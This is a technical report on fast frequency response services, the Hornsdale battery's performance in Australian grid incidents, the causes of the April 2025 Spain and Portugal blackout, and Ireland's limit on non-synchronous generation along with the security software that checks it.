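The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the National Electricity Market in Australia's eastern and southern states, used to buy its quickest frequency response on a six-second standard designed around conventional power stations. AEMO noted in *Initial operation of the Hornsdale Power Reserve Battery Energy Storage System* (2018) that a battery earned nothing extra for responding in a fraction of a second. In *Fast frequency response market ancillary service* (2021), the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules, created two "very fast" services, one to raise the frequency and one to lower it. Trading began on 9 October 2023, according to WattClarity's *Very fast FCAS, 2024 in review*, and the required volume of the raise service later rose to 100 MW.

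In Texas, the battery or customer delivers the whole contracted amount at once when the frequency falls to a preset level, instead of following a sloping line. A draft definition in ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2017) allowed 30 cycles for delivery, or half a second at 60 Hz, and required the response to last 15 minutes. It also let the control room call for the power by spoken instruction. After a deployment ended, the owner had 15 minutes to make the resource ready again. In its reserve plan for 2020, ERCOT (2019) limited the service to 450 MW.

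| | Dynamic Containment, Britain | Very fast raise service, mainland Australia | Fast Frequency Response, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Follows the frequency, steeply below 49.8 Hz | Frequency below 49.85 Hz | Preset threshold |
| Deadband | 0.015 Hz either side of 50 Hz | 0.15 Hz either side of 50 Hz | No response above the threshold |
| Full delivery | 1 second | 1 second | Half a second (2017 draft) |
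| Duration | 15 minutes | Until slower services take over, at about 6 seconds | 15 minutes (2017 draft) |
| Volume | 139 MW in the first auction, October 2020 | 100 MW after an early increase | Capped at 450 MW for 2020 |

The volumes come from different years, so they are a poor guide to relative size today. The Australian timings are the ones AEMO proposed in its *MASS Issues Paper* before launch. Six seconds is enough there because the market also buys slower services that take over. British and Texan batteries have to keep responding until the operator brings on reserve.

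Power that arrives after the frequency has reached its lowest point does nothing to limit the fall. *Requirements for Interdependent Reserve Types* (2020), a study of the Texas market, distinguishes the response that turbines nominally hold from the smaller amount they can deliver before the frequency reaches the critical threshold. A turbine holding 100 MW in reserve can deliver much less than that in time if its valves need ten seconds to respond and the frequency will reach the threshold in three.

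ERCOT also receives live data from the large customers whose relays disconnect them at 59.7 Hz, and it can call on them early when power is scarce. Otherwise, their response to frequency is "completely autonomous", according to answers the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2019) published after a webinar.

### How a large battery performed

The Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia, which Tesla supplied and Neoen operates, opened in late 2017 with 100 MW of output and 129 MWh of storage. AEMO advised on its settings. The engineering consultancy Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Year 1 Technical and Market Impact Case Study* reports that the battery responds when frequency is more than 0.15 Hz from 50 Hz and reaches 100 MW at 49 Hz, where automatic disconnection of customers begins on the Australian mainland. Its output rises by about 116 MW per hertz across that range. At 49.6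 Hz it gives 29 MW, or 29% of its rating, against 68% on the British curve. The gentler slope saves power for deeper falls but delivers less early on. The study notes that reaching full output at 49.5 Hz would limit the fall better.

The Hornsdale battery became famous on 14 December 2017, when a coal unit at Loy Yang in Victoria failed while producing nearly 550 MW. RenewEconomy, an Australian energy news site, reported that the battery injected 7.3 MW as the frequency slipped below 49.8 Hz, four seconds ahead of a coal station contracted to respond. Allan O'Neil, an energy market consultant, analysed the operating data in WattClarity's *FCAS in Action* (2018) and found that the battery had replaced less than a sixtieth of the lost power, although the story made it sound as if the battery had rescued the grid. Coal stations that were already running supplied most of the rest. The failed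 unit also took about half a minute to run down, so a response within milliseconds was not decisive.

The 7.3 MW was about what the battery's settings required. On its curve, that output corresponds to 49.79 Hz. Four days later, the battery responded to a loss of 689 MW in New South Wales, and AEMO judged that response fully consistent with expectations too. AEMO added that nobody had yet seen the battery deliver its full frequency response in a real event, because large deviations were rare.

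AEMO's *Queensland and South Australia system separation on 25 August 2018* (2019) describes a harder test. Lightning struck a tower carrying both circuits of the main link between Queensland and New South Wales, and the link disconnected two seconds later. The other states lost about 870 MW of imports, and their frequency began to fall at 0.12 Hz per second. Hornsdale was charging at 38 MW. Aurecon's logged data show that it had changed its output by 84.3 MW by the time the frequency reached 49.12 Hz, so it was discharging at about 46 MW. The curve gives a change of 84.9 MW at that frequency.

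An emergency control scheme then cut South Australia off from Victoria, 5.6 seconds after the loss of the Queensland link. South Australia had been exporting power, so its frequency rose to 50.46 Hz, at up to 0.65 Hz per second. The battery switched to absorbing power. AEMO found that the battery had helped to limit both the fall and the rise in frequency. The one large solar farm operating in the state did not begin to reduce output until about a second after the frequency had peaked.

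Meanwhile, AEMO's central software was making things worse. Its automatic generation control still used the frequency in New South Wales, which was low, so it signalled generators in South Australia and Queensland to produce more when both states already had too much power. Staff had to set up a separate control area for each state by hand. South Australia's was ready nearly seven minutes after the state separated, and Queensland's after about eight. Hornsdale did not depend on anyone noticing that the grid had split, because it responded to the frequency at its own terminals, which was the right one to use whether or not the state was still connected.

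Customers in Victoria and New South Wales fared worse. The frequency there fell to 48.95 Hz, and relays disconnected 997 MW of demand, 904 MW of it at smelters. In 2008 the same states had lost a larger import from Queensland, 1,091 MW, but the frequency had fallen only to 49.55 Hz, without any disconnections. Synchronous generators were producing 96% of the power in 2018, leaving rooftop panels aside, so a lack of conventional plant does not explain the difference. AEMO attributed much of it to changes in how generators' governors responded. Since the market began paying selected plants for response, many other generators had widened their deadbands or otherwise withdrawn their response, as the rules allowed. An operator that starts buying a set amount of response, instead of relying on generators to provide it as a matter of course, may get only the amount it buys.

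Britain's evidence is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Dynamic Containment started on 1 October 2020, and less than a day later a cable link failed while importing 1,000 MW. Faye Relton of National Grid ESO wrote in *A milestone moment* (2021) that the 139 MW of batteries under contract responded in under a second. They could have replaced at most 14% of the lost power, and that much only if the frequency had dropped to 49.5 Hz, so other sources must have made up most of the shortfall.

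### What people still decide

Staff at NESO, the system operator, choose how much response to buy. They usually buy it in a day-ahead auction, but sometimes they do not know the full requirement until the auction is over. NESO's *Real-time Dynamic Response Detailed Service Design* proposes buying more on the day. A controller would send a battery an instruction to start and later an instruction to stop. The owner would have two minutes to answer and could refuse only on technical or safety grounds. NESO would treat silence as a refusal to start or an agreement to stop, so that a lost message would not lead it to count on unavailable power. Between the two instructions, the battery would follow its curve automatically.

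The operator also chooses the shape of the curve and the tests that a device must pass to qualify. British units would qualify for the day-ahead and real-time markets together, and suspension from one would apply to both.

Rules on stored energy limit what else an owner can do with a battery. In NESO's example, a battery holding 30 MWh that needs 12 MWh for its day-ahead response contract can offer at most 18 MWh for other uses. At Hornsdale, the South Australian government reserves 70 MW of output for grid security, along with 10 MWh of energy, enough to supply the battery's full 100 MW for six minutes.

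NESO scores each unit on how closely its output followed the curve and reduces the payment for a poor score. Under the current real-time design, the deduction cannot exceed a set price per megawatt, or the unit's own price if that is lower. If the set price were £4, a unit that had asked for £10 and delivered nothing would still earn £6. The details may change before launch, but the deduction would never exceed the payment for the half-hour, even though a failed response could leave a city without power. Suspension from the market is a stronger sanction.

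NESO is also tightening its rules for batteries that are out of service. Owners can mark a battery as "disarmed" in their performance data when they have taken it out of service, sometimes on NESO's instruction, and the mark protects them from a penalty for not responding. ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026) reports that from January 2027 a new penalty linked to that mark will affect smaller and grouped batteries that do not trade in the Balancing Mechanism, NESO's real-time market. Ofgem's *Decision to approve Dynamic Response Services proposed amendments* (2026) includes the change.

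### How fast response can go wrong

A battery that has spent 15 minutes supporting the grid after one loss may have little energy left for the next, so the control room has to replace it with reserve and let it recharge. In the proposed real-time service, when a battery runs out of energy, its contracted quantity becomes zero at that moment, and NESO sends the cease instruction afterwards. NESO could pass over a unit whose energy might not last the first 15 minutes, but it would then need accurate data on every battery's charge.

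Non-delivery is hard to detect because the full service is rarely needed. O'Neil noticed that some units contracted to respond to the Loy Yang failure seemed to provide less than they should have, but public data were recorded every four seconds, too infrequently to show whether they had. A one-second service can do its essential work between two readings. Operators therefore have to rely on faster recorders at each site and on tests, and a test on a calm day may miss a fault that appears only in a real disturbance.

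Devices that share settings can all respond wrongly at once. On 25 August 2018, four South Australian wind farms with the same turbine model dropped to zero output because their protection misread the rapid fall and rise in frequency. The loss was small because winds were light, and it helped because the state had surplus power. In Queensland, several solar inverters switched off after exactly ten minutes of high frequency, which also helped. Either response could have been damaging if the frequency had been below 50 Hz. Batteries whose response grows with the frequency deviation are safer in this respect, because a small deviation changes each one's output only a little. With a common threshold, the full response comes at once, so if a modest loss of supply pulled the frequency just below the trigger, 450 MW of response could exceed the loss and push the frequency too high. A Tasmanian scheme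 that disconnects industrial customers reduces this risk by using the measured rate of change of frequency to calculate how much load to drop.

A device can also follow its curve perfectly and still cause trouble elsewhere. The scheme that cut off South Australia in 2018 was meant to stop a smelter in Victoria from staying connected to an isolated South Australian grid. It opened the link if flow from South Australia jumped by more than 200 MW, flow from the Victorian side dropped by more than 280 MW, and the frequency fell below 49.7 Hz, all at once. South Australian generators and the Hornsdale battery were correctly sending extra power towards Victoria, and together they met the condition on flow from South Australia. The battery's 84 MW was a large part of the 200 MW needed. AEMO concluded that its fast response had contributed to the separation, and that more or faster batteries would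 make a repeat more likely unless the scheme changed.

Much the same thing happened in Tasmania, where the controller on the undersea cable raised exports by 130 MW to support the mainland's frequency. Tasmania's frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays disconnected 80 MW of industrial load.

A battery that responds only to locally measured frequency can also miss a surge in imports. In South Australia in 2016, storm damage caused several generators to trip, and imports from Victoria surged until the link opened. The state's frequency then fell at more than 6 Hz per second, too fast for the relays that disconnect customers, and the whole state lost power. While the link was still closed, the rest of the grid held South Australia's frequency up, so such a battery would have had little to respond to during the surge.

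Engineers therefore gave Hornsdale another trigger. When equipment belonging to ElectraNet, the state's transmission company, detects a dangerous flow on the link, it signals the battery to discharge at 100 MW, which takes about a quarter of a second. If that is not enough, the scheme disconnects about 200 MW of customers, and as a last resort it separates the state from the rest of the grid. Nobody approves these steps as they happen. Here, though, ElectraNet's equipment measures the line and determines when the battery discharges.

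## The Spain and Portugal blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. Batteries that respond to frequency could have done little to prevent it, because the frequency started to collapse only in the last five seconds or so. The voltage had been rising for more than a minute by then, and the Spanish control room relied partly on manual switching to bring it down.

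The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E) convened 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Thirty came from regulators, and the rest from grid operators and regional coordination centres. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators led the panel, but Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission system, also had a member. The panel published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's accompanying briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel did not try to assign liability.

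### Two oscillations and their cure

Wind and solar were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity that day, mostly in the south-west, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. About ten conventional plants were running to control voltage, few of them in the south-west. The trade publication Strategic Energy Europe reported that one scheduled unit had dropped out the day before and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it.

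Power, voltage and frequency began to swing rhythmically half an hour before the collapse. The first oscillation started at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes, with a swing every 1.6 seconds (0.63 Hz). It stayed mostly within Spain and Portugal, and the panel traced it to the inverter controls of a plant in southern Spain. A slower oscillation, with a swing about every five seconds (0.21 Hz), began at 12:19 and lasted three minutes. During it, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against generators in eastern Europe, a pattern that grid operators know well.

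Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart RTE have an agreed procedure for damping such swings, and staff followed it. It worked, but most of the steps raised the voltage. Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, explains why in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026). A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces depends on the voltage, which normally changes little, but the amount it absorbs is proportional to the square of the current, so a line carrying half as much current absorbs only a quarter as much. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up.

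| Step | Purpose | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect ten transmission lines | Strengthen the network | Raised it, because the other lines carried less |
| Cut exports to France by turning down southern plants | Reduce flows over long distances | Raised it, because lines carried less |
| Disconnect some shunt reactors | Correct low voltage and improve damping | Raised it directly |
| Set the direct-current link to France to a fixed power | Stop the link from imitating an ordinary line | No direct effect |

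Turning down solar and wind plants also reduced the reactive power they absorbed, as the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, points out in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, which draws on the panel's interim report of October 2025 rather than the final one.

By 12:32 the swings had died away and the voltage on the 400 kV network had settled below 420 kV, within limits. Red Eléctrica had also requested measures that would take longer to have an effect. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that Portugal's operator agreed to accept less power from 12:45 at the earliest, and that the quickest thermal plant on offer needed about 90 minutes to warm up.

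### Eighty-four seconds

The times below are the panel's, as Bialek and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* report them.

| Time | What happened | What acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW, smaller ones lose 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW | Plant controls and rooftop solar protection, with some causes unknown |
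| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW | Overvoltage protection |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz trip, a loss of 727 MW | Overvoltage protection |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, a loss of 928 MW | Overvoltage protection in some cases, mostly unexplained |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and relays start disconnecting customers | Frequency relays |
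| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and then France open | Line protection |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the collapse is complete | Protection |

The final separation came seven seconds after the trips in the Badajoz and Seville regions at 12:33:17. Spain was short of power by then, but the direct-current link kept exporting to France until the end because staff had fixed its output to damp the oscillations.

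Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the panel's report reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The European method for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so no overvoltage violation was recorded in Spain during the blackout, the most severe in Europe in two decades.

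### How high voltage feeds itself

Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. When one tripped, that absorption stopped, and the lines that had carried its power also absorbed less because they were more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, whose protection systems then disconnected them, and the process repeated further away.

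According to Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), the first trip, in Granada, removed 355 MW of generation and 165 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power absorption. The next trip removed 582 MW and another 165 Mvar. (The panel's figure of 727 MW covers both Badajoz substations.) In about 20 seconds, the south of Spain lost 330 Mvar of absorption, not counting the effect of the more lightly loaded lines.

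As the voltage rose, the lines pushed it higher, because the reactive power they produce increases with the square of the voltage. At 10% above nominal voltage, a line produces 21% more reactive power than at nominal.

The low-frequency relays that disconnect customers made matters worse. Much of the customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, and disconnecting it further reduced the current on the lines. Bialek adds that, according to the investigation, blocking these relays would not have saved the grid.

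### Reactors that people switched by hand

A shunt reactor is a large coil that lowers the voltage around it by absorbing reactive power. It is either on or off. In Spain, control room staff switch reactors by hand, along with capacitors, which raise the voltage.

According to the panel, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's reactors was in service at 12:32. Staff could not connect the rest in time because manual switching takes some time. Until then manual switching had worked, and the panel credits it with helping to stabilise the voltage. Minutes earlier, operators had disconnected some reactors because the voltage was low during the oscillations, as they are supposed to. Once the oscillations ended, the voltage settled within limits, so for the next ten minutes operators had no urgent reason to reconnect them.

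The 58% can be confused with EPRI and Bialek's figure for France, where about half of the equipment can switch automatically, whether or not it is in use at a given moment.

Staff had 57 seconds from the start of the voltage rise until the Granada transformer tripped, and 76 seconds until the Badajoz trips. They would have had to notice the rise, decide that it was not another passing fluctuation, choose reactors in the right region and connect them. Operators usually have many minutes to act. One reactor would probably not have been enough, given the 330 Mvar lost in the first two trips. Some of the idle 42% was also too far away to help much, because reactive power does not travel well over long distances. A reactor in Galicia, for example, could have done little for Granada.

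pv magazine reports another handicap from the panel's findings. Operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power that the grid required from generators and what the generators were supplying.

The operators' workload may also have contributed. EPRI counts more than one hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, mostly of reactors and lines. If they were spread evenly from 9:00, when voltages became more variable, that would be one every two minutes. Security analysis software typically runs every five or ten minutes, so an operator switching at that pace is often working from an outdated assessment of the grid. EPRI argues that so many actions can impair operators' awareness of the state of the system, but does not show that this happened here. The panel attributes the idle reactors to the time that switching took.

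### What automatic switching could have done

The panel recommends that system operators control shunt reactors automatically. This is old technology, and the French operator already has it on about half of its equipment. A local controller measures the voltage and connects or disconnects the reactor when the voltage crosses a threshold. The operator sets only the threshold and the delay.

EPRI describes how such a scheme performed in Sweden in 2022. A fault lasted seven seconds, an extremely long time for a transmission grid, and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but EPRI concludes that the scheme helped prevent a collapse. It also warns that a badly designed scheme can switch too often or leave the voltage outside its limits, so engineers must choose the size and location of the devices carefully.

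Bialek notes that transmission voltages in Spain stayed below the country's 435 kV limit until 12:33:18. Reactors set to connect automatically at that limit would have responded six seconds before the collapse, after three large groups of plants had disconnected. Reactors set to connect at 420 kV, the upper limit in Portugal, would have had more time. The controllers would also need a delay of at least several seconds, because an oscillation with swings about five seconds apart could otherwise switch reactors on and off with every swing. The first minute of the voltage rise left time for such a delay, but the last seven seconds did not.

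Red Eléctrica (2025) doubts that reactors were the remedy, arguing in its account of the blackout that they are static and cannot make up for power plants that fail to provide the dynamic control the rules require. The technical point is sound, because a generator's voltage regulator adjusts continuously, while a reactor adds or removes its full amount at once. Red Eléctrica also has reason to stress this point, since its own staff switched the reactors and other companies ran the plants. Static equipment can still help against a voltage rise that takes a minute. But from 12:33:16, groups of plants were tripping about a second apart, and only continuous control had much chance of stopping the rise.

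The panel's simulations partly support both sides. Power Magazine reports that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica (2026) says that panel members from outside the company ran a simulation in which the conventional plants absorbed more reactive power, and the blackout did not happen. Neither account mentions a simulation in which the only change was automatic reactors, so how much these alone would have helped is a matter of judgement.

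### The other causes

In Spain, renewable plants had to operate at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. EPRI gives the range as 0.98 to 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt, so the 500 MW drop in output after 12:32:00 removed up to 100 Mvar of absorption before any large plant had tripped. The inverters could instead have absorbed more as the voltage rose, as they do in Britain and Portugal.

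Changing this would probably have helped more than automating the reactors, because the plants were in the south-west, where the voltage problem was worst and conventional plants were scarce. Their response would also have been continuous. There is some evidence for this in Portugal, where renewable plants above 1 MW contribute to voltage control and no generation tripped until 12:33:18, when the trouble in Spain spread. The comparison is imperfect, since Portugal also operates its 400 kV network within a tighter voltage limit. EPRI considers a fixed power factor workable as long as the operator obtains enough dynamic reactive power elsewhere, but Spain had little. Its only sources were the conventional plants and some equipment in the north.

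The panel found that several of those plants matched their required reactive power less than 75% of the time, the minimum under Spanish rules. Plant owners faced no financial penalty for falling below that minimum. EPRI cautions that the calculated requirement may ignore legitimate limits on some units, especially nuclear ones, and the panel also allows for possible exemptions.

The rule was weak. As EPRI describes it, a plant passes if it complies in 75% of the five-minute samples in an hour, so it may miss three out of twelve. The whole collapse took 84 seconds and could have affected at most two samples, so a plant that contributed nothing throughout could still have passed. Spain also required large generators to offer a reactive power range of only 15% of their rated output, while 33% for absorption is common elsewhere. A 1,000 MW plant therefore had to absorb only 150 Mvar, less than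 the absorption the grid lost in the Granada trip.

Spain's 400 kV network was also allowed to operate at up to 435 kV, while the limit in most of Europe is 420 kV. Power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so a legal voltage could be almost high enough to disconnect them. It is unclear how often such voltages were acceptable. The panel notes that they may occur occasionally, which the Spanish regulator confirmed, but EPRI interprets the regulator as having allowed them continuously.

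Some plants disconnected too early because their owners had set the overvoltage protection below the limit, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine wrong disconnections and points out that operators plan for the loss of any one element, not nine. That is a fair defence of its planning, but treating the nine as independent failures overstates the bad luck, because plants with similar settings in the same region are likely to trip together. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the third group tripped.

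Rooftop solar also contributed. Data from two inverter manufacturers show systems switching off as the transmission voltage rose, and neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could see or control most of them. Homes with disconnected panels drew more power from the grid, which reduced the power flowing through some transmission lines and raised the voltage further.

Low inertia was not one of the causes. Red Eléctrica reports that Spain had more inertia than ENTSO-E recommends. The panel's simulations showed that even more would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, because too many generators disconnected too quickly. A minimum inertia limit like Britain's addresses a different kind of failure.

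### Decisions that had hours to run

Events in the last 84 seconds moved too fast for manual control, but there had been hours to make some of the decisions that left Spain vulnerable. EPRI listened to recordings, supplied by Endesa, of calls between Red Eléctrica and the distribution company in the south-west. Red Eléctrica's operators knew that the south was short of plants able to control voltage. They cited the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to bringing on more. EPRI could not tell from the calls whether the operators thought they were allowed to depart from it.

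Voltages were already high enough around 10:30 to disconnect some large customers, yet staff kept managing them mainly by switching reactors and lines. EPRI asks why nobody started hydro plants, which can respond quickly and which other grids use to damp oscillations. The recordings come from a company in dispute with Red Eléctrica, and EPRI had no access to what the control room's software was showing. Still, a plant started at 10:30 would have been controlling voltage automatically at 12:32, without anyone having to react within a minute. To make that decision, the operators needed clearer authority and better information, and faster reactions would not have helped.

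### What Spain has changed

Red Eléctrica responded to the final report by saying that the company "did not fail". pv magazine interpreted the report as dividing responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the generators and the regulations. The electricity companies' association commissioned a separate study, which blamed Red Eléctrica's management of the system, according to Strategic Energy Europe. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, opened investigations into Red Eléctrica for possible "very serious" breaches of electricity law and into the large generating companies for possible "serious" ones. As of August 2026, Bialek knew of no results from the investigations.

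In the largest change so far, Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025, and further rules on voltage control had followed by 2026. This directly addresses the problem of plants running at a fixed power factor, but the grid benefits only once plants have obtained authorisation and shown that they can control voltage.

The panel also recommends that Spain keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, limit sudden changes in plants' output, check protection settings, and give operators a live view of reactive power margins. It says small solar systems should be able to stay connected during brief periods of high voltage, and emergency schemes should respond to fast voltage changes as well as low frequency. These recommendations are all voluntary, and many involve rules and equipment that others control.

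Red Eléctrica says that many of the recommendations are already in place or under way, and that it will study whether the others are practical. The company does not specify in its statement which group includes automatic reactor switching, and Bialek does not list it among the changes Spain has made.

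## Ireland's ceiling on wind, solar and imports, and the software that checks it

Spain and Portugal share one frequency with most of continental Europe, so power stations in many other countries help to steady it. The island of Ireland has its own small grid without that help. EirGrid operates the transmission system in Ireland, and SONI operates it in Northern Ireland. Only direct-current cables connect the island to Great Britain, and they carry power but provide no inertia.

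The grid met its limits early because it is small. *Enhancing Decision Support Tools in Ireland and Northern Ireland Control Centres*, a paper by Val Escudero, Ryan and other engineers at the two companies, reports that demand in 2019 ranged from 2.5 GW to 6.5 GW. If a 500 MW cable had failed at full import when demand was lowest, the grid would have lost a fifth of its supply at once. By about 2020 the island had more than 5.5 GW of wind and solar, over twice its lowest demand. The operators had to limit the share of supply that could come through inverters and cables at any moment, and they still enforce a ceiling on it.

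### What the ceiling measures

The ceiling applies to system non-synchronous penetration, or SNSP:

SNSP = (inverter-based generation + net imports) / (demand + net exports)

Suppose demand is 5,000 MW and wind and solar produce 4,000 MW. If the island exports 500 MW, SNSP is 4,000 / 5,500, or about 73%, which is within the present ceiling of 75%. If it imports 500 MW, SNSP is 4,500 / 5,000, or 90%, and the control room would have to cut wind and solar by 750 MW, to 3,250 MW. Stopping the imports alone would not be enough, because 4,000 MW out of 5,000 is still 80%. Imports count against the ceiling even if a British gas-fired power station generated the power, since its turbine does not rotate in step with the Irish grid.

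The operators have used a revised formula since May 2025, at first as a trial. EirGrid and SONI's *System Non-Synchronous Penetration Calculation Update* (2025) adds discharging batteries to the top of the fraction and charging batteries to the bottom. At the ceiling, 200 MW of charging allows another 150 MW of wind. The formula now also counts rooftop solar and small wind turbines. The control room has no live readings from them, so it estimates their output from their capacity and conditions at large sites, much as the British control room adds an allowance for small generators to its inertia total.

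SNSP is only a single-ratio proxy for three dangers. The operators' studies had found that with a lot of wind, frequency might change too fast, generators might fall out of step after a short circuit, and voltage might become unstable. The ratio can be misleading. At a given demand, an SNSP of 75% leaves the same number of megawatts for synchronous plant whether three machines supply them at full output or seven similar machines supply them at part load, but the seven store more than twice as much energy.

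### From 50% to 75%

The ceiling was 50% in 2010, when the operators' first studies produced the measure. Kennedy (2024), then EirGrid's head of future operations, reports in *Collaboration is Key to Accelerating the Energy Transition* that the operators raised the ceiling to 75% through five trials of five percentage points each. He credits new payments for reserve and other services, better control room software, repeated studies and a higher RoCoF limit.

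EirGrid and SONI's *Operational Policy Roadmap 2025-2035* (2025) describes how the two companies change a limit. Engineers study a proposed change in simulations, and a joint committee of the companies decides whether to try it on the live grid. Operations staff can suspend a trial at any time. The committee later ends the trial, extends it or makes the new limit permanent. In Britain, by contrast, a regulator has to approve a new inertia limit.

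The RoCoF limit took longest to change. Staying within the old limit of 0.5 Hz per second after losing a 500 MW cable required 0.5 × 50 / (2 × 0.5) = 25 GVA·s of inertia, more than the 23 GVA·s that the operators then kept as a minimum. At 1 Hz per second, the same loss requires only 12.5 GVA·s. But generators had to show in field tests that they could stay connected while the frequency changed that fast, and the local network companies had to change settings. A live trial began in June 2020 and ended in May 2023, when the operators adopted the new limit. Hurtado, Jafarian and colleagues (2024) write in *Stability Assessment of Low-Inertia Power Systems* that the whole process took more than a decade.

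The ceiling was 65% around 2020, when Val Escudero and colleagues wrote, and 75% by 2023. Hurtado and colleagues, most of whom work for EirGrid, expected 80% in 2025, and the 2025 roadmap also scheduled a trial at 80% for early that year. The trial had not begun by June 2026, according to EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through / Active Power Recovery / Rate of Change of Frequency* (2026), and the operators' constraint notice of 28 August 2026 still gives 75%. The operators had planned to drop the ceiling in 2027, when more local limits could replace it, but that date now looks hard to meet. They had also planned to be able to run at 95% by 2030.

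### What is holding up the 80% trial

The obstacle is demand, mainly from data centres. When a short circuit makes the voltage dip, the data centres' protection switches them to backup supplies, which leaves the grid with too much power and raises its frequency. In January 2022 one such fault cut data centre demand by 74 MW. On 6 June 2026 a fault in central Dublin cut it by about 480 MW, just over half of what the data centres were using.

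Every incident so far involved a short circuit on only one of a circuit's three phases. EirGrid estimates from its models that a short circuit on all three could remove 90% of data centre demand. That demand peaked at about 1,000 MW in June 2026, so such a fault could have removed about 900 MW, the largest loss the operators allow for.

The RoCoF equation also applies when frequency rises. With 23 GVA·s of inertia, losing 900 MW of demand would raise the frequency at 0.98 Hz per second, just inside the limit. With 28 GVA·s, the rate would be 0.80 Hz per second. Ireland's operators have raised their minimum inertia to 28 GVA·s for now, with help from two large synchronous condensers, while Britain has lowered its minimum.

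Controllers also have to prepare for the loss. They trade with Britain to reduce exports, because one fault could trip an exporting cable and the data centres together. They can also tell data centres to use less power. EirGrid has made wind farms respond to smaller changes in frequency, and if the frequency rises too far, relays disconnect some of them. The data centres return to the grid automatically over about a minute. If relays have disconnected wind farms in the meantime, the returning demand could leave the grid short of power. EirGrid is considering whether to coordinate the data centres' return over a longer period.

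In April 2026 EirGrid asked the Irish regulator to require large customers to stay connected through such faults. It then tested what the grid would need if they did not. In simulations of a 2,300 MW loss, the grid needed about 60 GVA·s of inertia and 700 MW of additional battery charging capacity, and wind farms still had to disconnect. EirGrid rejected this as too risky. It was arguing for its own proposal, and its scenario assumed data centre demand of 2,000 MW, which is twice the June peak but roughly what data centres have already contracted for.

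### Eight hundred faults every five minutes

SNSP is a rule of thumb, so the control rooms also test the grid's actual state with the Wind Security Assessment Tool (WSAT), a type of software known as online dynamic security assessment. WSAT started in Dublin in September 2010 and covered the whole island from November 2012, according to EirGrid's *DS3 WSAT Workstream Plan 2016* (2016). At that stage it produced a result every 15 minutes, and it did not check frequency until December 2014. It now runs every five minutes.

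Each run starts with a snapshot of which lines and machines are in service and how much power flows through them. The control room's main computer system estimates this snapshot from live measurements. The software adds models of how generators, wind farms and protection equipment behave, then simulates about 800 faults, each the loss of one element, such as a line or a generator.

One part of the software simulates the moments after each fault to check whether generators stay in step and how far and fast the frequency moves. Another calculates voltages and line loads once the grid has settled. The software uses slightly tighter limits than the operating limits, to allow for errors in the models. A simulation fails if the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF), averaged over half a second, exceeds 0.9 Hz per second or the frequency exceeds 50.8 Hz, compared with operating limits of 1 Hz per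 second and 51 Hz.

The controller's screen shows whether the grid would survive all the faults and how much margin remains. It lists any dangerous faults and suggests corrections. A graph compares the wind forecast and actual wind output with the most wind the grid could safely take.

The calculation takes up to five minutes, and its result stays in use until the next one arrives, so a controller may be looking at the grid as it was almost ten minutes ago. That delay would make the tool useless for responding to a fault, but it matters much less for finding out which faults would be dangerous, because the answer usually changes more slowly.

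Some corrections, such as starting a cold thermal plant, need more notice than that. Since December 2020 the Irish software, renamed the Look-Ahead Security Assessment Tool (LSAT), has also tested the grid hours ahead. Val Escudero and colleagues describe a design that creates up to ten future versions of the grid, up to 24 hours ahead, from plant schedules, demand forecasts and planned outages, and updates them every half hour. If a version fails the test, the software suggests a change to the schedule and can retest the grid with that change.

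### What the software found in a month

Hurtado and colleagues examined the five-minute results for June 2023, a month with relatively low inertia. The software completed 8,594 of a possible 8,640 runs. In 418 of them, or 4.9%, at least one simulated fault broke a limit, though the grid itself was within limits every time.

| Problem that a fault would have caused | Runs | Share of the 418 |
|---|---|---|
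| Voltage outside its permitted range | 160 | 38% |
| Frequency changing too fast | 116 | 28% |
| Generators falling out of step | 67 | 16% |
| Frequency too high | 49 | 12% |
| Frequency too low | 26 | 6% |

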